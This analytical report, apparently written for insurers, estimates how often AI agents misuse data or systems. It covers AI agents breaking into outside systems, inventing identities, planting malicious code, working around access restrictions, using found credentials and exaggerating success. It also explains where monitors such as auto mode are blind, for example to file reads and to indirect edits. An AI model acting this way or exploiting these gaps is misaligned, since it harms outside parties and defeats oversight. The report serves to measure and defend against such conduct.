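The insurer can't use 4 per 100,000 as the base rate for its own agents. The rate could be too high for office work because Anthropic had instructed the models to break into systems and switched off the safeguards that its public products use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says security tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. A claims agent that cannot open a file has much less reason to attack another company.

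Anthropic tested its controls on the three incidents in its first review and found that the classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a more general control, an automatic check that evaluates each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic calculates that this check would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the research model. The last figure may be low because that run looked so much like an ordinary security exercise.

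But the rate could also be far too low for office work. An agent in a security test has to break into a system before it can misuse an outsider's data, while the insurer's agent already has permission to open thousands of medical reports. If it reads five that it doesn't need for its task, a search like Anthropic's would miss the misuse because there would be no sign of unexpected internet access. Anthropic was also looking for serious incidents, and reading a medical report unnecessarily would not count as one. The rate of 4 per 100,000 therefore measures break-ins during security tests and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on misuse at the insurer.

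### A rate of 82%

Anthropic also simulated the conditions behind the incidents. It gave models a capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within the permitted systems, along with a realistic simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. These actions included inventing a false identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into an outsider's system, so the rates cover more than data theft.

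These were new simulated runs, not replays of the original incident, and another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning also correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic therefore warns against reading too much into the absolute rates, and it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

The simulation and the first review can both be accurate. Let q be the share of runs that meet a risky condition, r the misuse rate in those runs, and s the misuse rate in all the others. The overall rate is:

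base rate = q × r + (1 − q) × s

Suppose the insurer's agents complete 500 runs a day, and one run in 1,000 involves a task that the agent cannot complete as instructed. If agents misuse data in 30% of those runs and in one in 100,000 of the rest, the base rate is about 3 in 10,000, or one case a week. If a change to the permissions on a shared folder then makes one task in ten impossible, the base rate rises to 3%, or 15 cases a day, though the model is the same. An analyst who relied that day on a rate measured in an ordinary month would underestimate misuse by a factor of about 100.

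### Running the same moment again

Testers can repeat an agent's run hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with an employee. An insurer, for example, can't put a dishonest handler back in the same situation to find out whether an on-screen warning would have stopped her. ELICIT's developers had only 19 days of staged thefts to work with.

Anthropic did this by restarting its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts. The table shows how often two models continued after a change to what they saw.

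| Model and point in the run | Change | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | A notice that the company did not permit access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | None | 100% |
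| Mythos 5, same points | A reminder of the permitted systems, three steps earlier | 60% |
| Mythos 5, same points | The same reminder, immediately beforehand | 10% |

Nearly all of the 23% of Opus 4.7 runs counted as "carried on" involved only reading the company's public pages or data. More evidence that the company was real barely changed this model's behaviour, but evidence that it lacked authorisation had a larger effect. The Mythos 5 results suggest that an instruction at the start of a long task may lose much of its effect by the end.

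Reruns can also correct a conclusion drawn from a single case. In July, Anthropic noted that its research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped after recognising a real target, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the research model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may have been luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

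The same model gave up much more readily when Anthropic added an instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty. It then ended the task every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The insurer may therefore want to let its agents report failure, since an agent that must produce a storm summary has more reason to search where it shouldn't.

Replays also have weaknesses. They start partway through a run, so the model may continue misbehaviour already in its transcript. In longer replays, another model simulates the tools' responses. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results, and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

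The behaviour also occurred outside security exercises. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that models could complete only by crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely of its models to try.

### AISI's live tests and simulations

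In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them access to the live internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

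The 19 actions are a poor basis for a rate because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The share of runs with at least one such action is a better measure, and it was 8% (ten of 122). Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 runs (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

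The 8% rate is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first review, although both sets of models had reduced safeguards and were told to break into something. Several conditions probably contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how agents could use the internet. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access.

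AISI later tested similar behaviour in a simulation with no access to real systems and with the models' protective classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked before acting. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

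Clearer instructions reduced the rate thirtyfold in one set of tests. In results that AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% come from separate reports and may cover different sets of runs, so comparing them is less useful than comparing the 12% with the 0.4%.

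AISI had also measured how often models break any rule of its security tests, including by taking prohibited shortcuts that harm no one. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 broke the rules almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but completed none of the simulated attacks, so a model's overall rate of rule-breaking is a weak guide to how often it will do something serious.

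### When the cases came to light

Most of the misuse that Anthropic found had gone unnoticed for months. The earliest cases in its first review dated from April, and the January incident was discovered only in August. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations affected by the first set of incidents, and the two it reached had not detected anything. Before the summer, Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

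AISI found its incident sooner, but still took up to three days. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had built a monitor for the agents' actions during the test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. The article doesn't give the date of the break-in or its discovery, so the case cannot be used to estimate how long such access goes unnoticed.

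Because some cases are discovered late, any rate based on known cases is provisional. If Anthropic had published its rate in July and never looked again, the January run would have been counted as free of misuse. Outside reviewers may find more cases. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents. AISI also plans a METR review of its own case.

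### Closer to ordinary work

The closest available figures for everyday use come from OpenAI, which simulated the release of GPT-6 Astra to its own programmers. It took 54,218 past tasks that staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and removed the last response from each conversation. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final response, while another AI system simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitor then read the models' reasoning and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

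The monitor gave a grade of 3 or higher to 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Grade 3 means a reasonable user probably would not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, such as uploading private data to an unapproved service or deleting files without asking. Less serious flags were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, but many were for things like exaggerated claims of success. If the insurer's agents had Astra's rate of serious flags, 500 runs a day would produce about one serious flag every three days.

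These are alert rates, which may differ from the rates of misuse. If the monitor wrongly flagged one innocent response in 2,000, about 27 of Astra's 34 serious flags would be false. The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. If the monitor detected 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often as Sol even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

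The simulation was reasonably realistic. When a model was asked to pick the original of two records, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, so Astra may have behaved differently in some of the simulated tasks.

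OpenAI also tested the models in simulated office applications, including email, messaging and sales software. It made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. Astra sent data where it should not have in 4.3% of cases and Sol in 14.1%. OpenAI then gave both models the rules that its users' agents normally receive about when to ask for confirmation. Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's was almost unchanged at 4.5%. The results support OpenAI's view that Astra is more careful in office work and make it less likely that weaker monitoring explains the whole difference in the coding simulation.

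The rates were much higher in a separate test, in which each run began just after the agent had met a restriction, such as a message denying access. At their highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and OpenAI had removed its additional controls, but the insurer's agents will often meet the same kind of message.

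Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's office and coding tests but much worse in AISI's simulated attacks. An insurer that chose between them by one overall misuse rate could easily pick the wrong model for its work. It would learn more by running both on copies of its own tasks, including some that they can't complete with the access they have.

### The measured rates

The rates below measure different things. Some count successful access, while others include attempts, other kinds of harmful acts, or unconfirmed flags.

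| Result | Unit | Setting | Safeguards | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to real systems: 6 in 141,006 (0.004%) | Evaluation run | Break-in exercises with internet left open by mistake | Public-product safeguards off | Anthropic |
| Known serious incidents: 7 runs in about 481 million | Transcript | Evaluations, training and agent logs | Off in the seven runs | Anthropic |
| Severely harmful action: 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 | Simulated run | Impossible break-in task, with an AI auditor encouraging misbehaviour | Not stated | Anthropic |
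| Unsanctioned action: 10 in 122 (8%) | Evaluation run | Break-in challenge with live internet | Cyber classifiers off | AISI |
| Completed attack: 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated run | Security challenge with simulated outside targets | Cyber classifiers off | AISI, reported by Help Net Security |
| Out-of-scope behaviour by Astra: 12%, or 0.4% with explicit limits | Simulated run | Security challenge with simulated internet | Not stated | AISI, reported by OpenAI |
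| Serious flag: 0.063% for Astra, 0.135% for Sol | Final response to a coding task | Replayed staff work with simulated tools | Normal Codex software and instructions | OpenAI |
| Data sent where it should not go: 4.5% for Astra, 8.8% for Sol | Test case | Deliberately difficult office tasks | Confirmation rules on | OpenAI |
| Successful prompt injection: 8.5% for Astra, 27.0% for Sol | Scenario with 15 attempts | Selected attacks on coding, tool and computer use | On for Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI |

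## What an alert about an AI agent is worth

Calculating precision from a misuse rate also requires a detection rate and a false-positive rate, and few companies publish both for software that monitors AI agents. Anthropic has published both for auto mode, the check in Claude Code that would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the company's own incident. Auto mode stops a suspicious tool call before it runs, so each block counts as an alert.

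### How auto mode judges a tool call

Suppose the insurer's storm-summary agent runs in Claude Code and proposes a command that would upload the finished summary to a public file-sharing site. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the software decides whether to allow a call:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set.
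2. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including system commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a separate language model. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the answer is to block, the model judges the call again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides.

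The upload would reach the classifier, whose default rules forbid sending internal data to a service the user never named.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach it. However, the classifier also lacks useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

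The biggest limitation for data access is that file reads never reach the classifier, so auto mode raises no alert if the agent opens five medical histories it doesn't need. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's current documentation, describes a partial safeguard. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside its working folders. The user can then allow all later reads of this kind. Auto mode therefore mainly checks what an agent does with data, and its error rates don't cover unnecessary reading.

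### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested auto mode on tool calls from its employees' sessions, on real overeager actions, and on data thefts it generated for the test.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Innocent calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misuse allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Misuse allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

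The slower check is well worth having because it raises the likelihood ratio for overeager actions from 11 to about 208. Among 10,000 innocent calls, the filter would flag 850, and the slower check would clear all but 40 of them. It would also clear about one in nine of the overeager actions the filter had caught.

The 17% miss rate comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Chance affects the 5.7% much less, but real thefts may not resemble the synthetic ones.

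In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the changes did more harm than good.

The false-positive rate may be slightly too high, since Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were innocent. If one in 1,000 of them was overeager, about eight of the 40 blocks were correct. The miss rates may also not hold for an agent that is trying to avoid detection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit for OpenAI's similar system.

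Auto mode's default classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The article, published in August, gives no new false-positive rate, so the March figures are still the best basis for calculating precision.

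### From 0.4% to a precision

The table applies the March rates for overeager actions to a million tool calls.

| Base rate (per tool call) | Misuses blocked | Misuses allowed | Innocent calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |

The wide interval around the 17% miss rate barely affects precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be 19% if auto mode missed 8% of overeager actions and 15% if it missed 30%. The interval has a much larger effect on the number of misuses auto mode would allow, which would be 80 per million calls at the lower miss rate and 300 at the higher one.

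Published rates don't establish which row fits an office. OpenAI's monitor raised serious flags on 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding responses. That rate falls between the first two rows, but one response can involve many tool calls.

The same unit problem affects a figure from Gusto, a company that sells software to small businesses. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that roughly 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May contained a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a harmless session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he saw made sense. Gusto would have to read a random sample of blocks to find out whether that is typical.

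### What a false block costs

A precision of 2% can be acceptable because a false block usually does little harm. The agent can try another way. Anthropic returns the reason for a block to the agent and tells it to look for a safer route without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to decide.

OpenAI lets its coding agent, Codex, act freely inside a restricted area, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the second agent reviewed 720 and refused seven. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

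Under the cost rule for alerts, blocking can be worthwhile even at low precision. Suppose a false block costs the insurer £1 on average, allowing for occasional interruptions, and a correct block prevents £500 of harm. Blocking then pays when the odds of misuse exceed 1 to 500, a precision of about 0.2%. Even at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, auto mode's precision is about 2%, ten times that threshold. Sending each block to an analyst for a £25 check pays only above a precision of about 5%. At that base rate, the insurer should therefore let auto mode block calls but not investigate every block.

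A retry can still be more harmful than the first attempt. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. False blocks are a separate problem for overnight jobs. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run after repeated blocks, but according to the current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and carries on. A false block could then leave 30 claims out of the storm summary, and the handler might not notice.

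### Reusing a threshold for different work

An organisation that has tested a detector in one department can use it in another without a new test if misuse and innocent calls look the same in both and only the frequency of misuse differs. The detection rate and false-positive rate then stay the same, because the first is measured only on misuse and the second only on innocent calls. The odds that a call is misuse, before any alert, do change. In the precision table, moving from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the odds that a flagged call is misuse by about ten, which raises precision from 17% to 68%.

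The best threshold may still move. Combining the odds form of Bayes' rule with the cost rule gives the weakest evidence worth acting on:

required likelihood ratio = (F / M) / odds of misuse before the alert

With the insurer's costs of £1 and £500, a call needs a likelihood ratio of about 20 to justify an alert when one call in 10,000 is misuse, but only about 2 when one in 1,000 is. The insurer could therefore use a looser setting where misuse is more common. These ratios apply to calls that only just reach the alert threshold, not to the average across all alerts.

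None of this holds if innocent behaviour has also changed, for example because a new model runs system commands for work that the old one did with file tools. More innocent calls then reach the classifier, and some look dangerous. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 4% while misuse rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, precision would stay at 17%, but an insurer that updated only the base rate would expect 68%.

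The two changes can easily occur together. If a permissions update makes many tasks impossible, more agents overstep, and the rest try unusual commands to finish their work.

Checking for a change in innocent behaviour is easy because innocent calls are plentiful. If the insurer runs 1,000 innocent calls from the new department through the detector, it should see about four blocks at the old false-positive rate and about 40 at the higher one. Checking the detection rate is harder because it requires examples of misuse from the same kind of work.

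### A test where a block told almost nothing

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for routine computer maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs, deleting stale files or restarting faulty services. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a system that also listed other tickets and other people's jobs under similar names. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch.

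The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model checked each one against the rule. A person rechecked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It blocked the other 19.0%, along with 19.8% of the safe actions, so its likelihood ratio was about 1, and a block barely changed the odds that an action was unsafe. Of the 49 blocked actions, 55% were unsafe, compared with 56% of all actions.

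That 55% is far above the 17% that auto mode would reach on ordinary calls at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but only because misuse was so common in the test that blocking actions at random would have done as well.

Some unsafe actions got through because the classifier never saw them. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. Auto mode allows such edits without showing them to the classifier. They made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unsafe. But even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier blocked only 30% of the unsafe ones, compared with 32% of the safe ones.

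Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. Their test focuses on cases where authorisation is doubtful and puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, whereas most calls in ordinary work are far from the limits of what is authorised. They also counted a blocked command again each time the agent retried it, which inflated the false-positive rate. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which introduces another test of agents at such decision points, adds that holding back may be defensible when authorisation is this unclear. Some of the 22 "false" blocks may therefore be ones a careful colleague would have made.

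The test is still relevant to an insurer. The wording of a request made no clear difference, and auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions even when the request named its target explicitly or almost explicitly. It may have mattered more that the forbidden targets were close to the permitted ones. Claims databases have many records like this, where an agent may need claim 4417 for its task but have no reason to open claim 4418, which is someone else's.

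The stress test also shows that the same threshold can produce different error rates on different systems. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of safe actions on low-impact systems and 34.8% on high-impact ones, such as live services, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. A company that measured the false-positive rate on low-impact test systems would have expected about four false blocks among the 46 safe actions on high-impact systems, but there were 16.

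### One command with two effects

A classifier also can't distinguish between two calls if its input is the same for both. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, where someone has changed the build instructions, it also deletes the source code. For a classifier given only the command, the likelihood ratio for this pair is exactly 1.

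Wu and colleagues built a checker called Caper that runs the command first in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which outside addresses it tried to reach. A language model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper keeps or discards the result. In one recorded case, Caper blocked a script that was supposed to check a program's dependencies but also opened a file of credentials and tried to connect to the internet.

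The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, and on 102 harmless counterparts that used the same request and command. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. One of the six was Anthropic's auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so that system's result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. The hidden damage was always a deleted or overwritten file, so the test doesn't show how well Caper would stop leaks.

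### A hundred misuses with one cause

In the precision table, each misuse is a separate accident, but many agents can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the insurer runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and, for simplicity, auto mode's March error rates apply to whole sessions. If one session a day involves misuse, the insurer gets about 40 false alerts and slightly less than one true alert a day, a precision of 2%.

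Now suppose misuse occurs on only one day in a hundred, when hidden instructions in a shared template cause it in 100 sessions at once. The average is still one misuse a day, but the pattern of alerts is very different.

| | One misuse every day | 100 misuses on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on an ordinary day | 41 | 40 |
| Precision on an ordinary day | 2% | 0% |
| Alerts on the bad day | – | 123 |
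| Precision on the bad day | – | 68% |
| Precision over 100 days | 2% | 2% |

An analyst who saw 123 alerts on the bad day would have strong evidence that something had happened, though if he knew only the average, he would expect nearly all of them to be false. If false alerts are independent, an ordinary day nearly always brings between 20 and 60. He wouldn't need to check all 123. If he picked five at random, the chance that all five were false would be about 1 in 280. After finding the template, he could search the log for every session that used it, including the 17 that auto mode missed.

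The insurer could investigate only when the daily count passes 60. At 12 checks an hour, this would save about 330 hours over the other 99 days, but it would leave every isolated misuse uninvestigated. It therefore suits an organisation that worries much more about shared causes than about single accidents.

Misses can cluster too. Anthropic's 17% is an average, so it could mean that auto mode has a 17% chance of missing each overeager action, or that it always misses about one kind of action in six. If the template caused a kind of action that it always misses, auto mode would pass all 100 sessions and the count would stay at 40.

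False alarms cluster for equally ordinary reasons. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the code repositories linked to it. If the insurer moved its claims archive to a new cloud store without adding the store to the trusted list, auto mode could block every session that tried to write there. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Claude Code can also refuse a call because the server that checks it returned no verdict, so a server fault could cause a cluster of refusals unrelated to misuse.

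A surge in alerts is a reason to look for a shared cause, which may be harmless. If the insurer had four harmless surges for each one caused by misuse, a surge would have a 20% chance of coming from misuse, ten times the usual precision. Grouping the alerts by rule and destination would help the analyst, because a few checks could be enough to explain the whole group.

### When people approve the calls

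Without auto mode, Claude Code asks its user to approve risky calls, so an organisation should compare auto mode's errors with the errors users make when they decide themselves. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. It takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people click without reading.

Acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness. If 999 of every 1,000 prompts were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests, but that rate doesn't show that it fails to check them. To measure attention, a tester has to plant dangerous commands and count how many of them people reject.

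Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits Axelsson's fear that people learn to ignore alarms.

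The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The company that ran the comparison sells auto mode. Still, the gap is too large for any of these to explain easily.

A larger weakness is that the test measured only detection, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Users reject about 3% of prompts in real work, so the testers' 13.6% detection rate suggests a likelihood ratio of about 4 or 5. Auto mode's 89% detection rate and its 0.4% false-positive rate from March give a ratio of about 220. Both ratios are rough because they mix results from different settings, but they differ by a factor of almost 50.

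Having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would have helped very little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

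Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

Warning people about the danger may not be enough. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 70% of those who knew of an incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The survey doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who use agents heavily may see both more incidents and more approval prompts.

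Prompts also give users little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so a user, like a classifier that sees only the command, can't tell from the prompt what the script will do.

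Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One Gusto engineer checks each call by hand when an agent works on the company's production infrastructure. A specialist who examines a few commands on a system he knows may well do better than a paid tester. But the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue was only part of the problem.

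## Decoys, fixed rules and narrower permissions

Nearly everything a classifier or reviewer judges is innocent, however good they are. A decoy, by contrast, produces a signal that innocent work should almost never trigger. A data-flow rule blocks certain transfers without estimating whether they are misuse, and narrower permissions reduce the data an agent can reach.

### Files that no task needs

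A decoy is a file, password or tool that looks useful but has no part in anyone's work. The insurer might add an invented claim to its database or leave a fake password in a settings file, and raise an alert whenever someone opens the claim or tries the password.

Suppose one session in 10,000 involves misuse, and 20% of those sessions touch a decoy, compared with one in 100,000 innocent sessions. In a million sessions, 20 of the 100 misuse sessions and about ten innocent ones would then touch a decoy, so precision is 67%. The decoys miss four misuses in five, so they can't be the only detector, but their likelihood ratio is 20,000, compared with 90 for the insurer's ordinary detector.

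That ratio depends on how often innocent sessions touch a decoy. If agents search so broadly that one innocent session in 1,000 touches a decoy, the same 20 true alerts come with about 1,000 false ones, and precision falls to 2%.

Finding out which rate applies takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, the insurer would need to see 300,000 innocent sessions without any contact to be 95% confident that the rate was at most 1 in 100,000.

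### Decoys tested on people

In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) measured both sides of this ratio for intruders who use someone else's account. The work first appeared in a paper with Salvatore Stolfo, *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). Fifty-two computer science students, in four groups of 13, hid decoys such as fake tax returns and medical records on their own computers for about a week. The groups with 10, 20, 30 and 40 decoys opened them by accident 2, 6, 9 and 24 times, respectively.

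Forty participants then played intruders searching a colleague's computer for information worth stealing. All 40 opened at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 17 did so in the first minute.

Detection was excellent, but innocent users also opened decoys often enough to matter. Even in the group with ten decoys, they opened one on about 2% of user-days. If an intruder were active on one user-day in 10,000, under 0.5% of flagged user-days would involve an intruder at that false-positive rate, even with perfect detection.

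Many of the accidents probably came from software. After the Downloads folder, the music folder had the most false alarms, and Ben Salem attributes these mainly to media players that open every file while looking for new songs. The players opened the decoys too, since only the owner knew which files those were. An AI agent searching a shared drive could set off false alarms in much the same way.

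### Decoys tested on AI agents

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on attacking agents in a small laboratory. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that exposed a real key. In the first trial, the decoys, including a backup file with a fake key, were beside this weakness. The agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in both decoy settings, but Ghifiardi ran each only once.

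Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one. Attacking agents used it in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system cut off their access each time. This shows that a fake key works when it is on the attacker's route, but the instructions had told the agents where to look, so the trial does not show that they would find it unaided. Both trials used small models that run on an ordinary computer.

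In a later trial, a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, used the fake key instead and lost its access. Another legitimate agent, built on a different model, saw the bait but did not use it. Ghifiardi counts the first case as a false positive and recommends short, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute suspension in the experiment.

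The insurer might reasonably count it as a true positive, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it. GPT-6 Astra did the same with a real key in OpenAI's coding simulation. Trying a fake password is a better signal than opening a fake document, because an agent can have an innocent reason to read a file but rarely has one to log in with a password it found there.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) detects prompt injection by placing traps in the agent's list of tools. One fake tool was called "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", a name chosen so that no agent would use it by accident. The system also planted fake credentials and checked details such as bank accounts and email domains against a list of approved values. With GPT-4o-mini, it caught 117 of the 129 attacks that the agent obeyed (91%) and raised no alerts in 485 benign runs.

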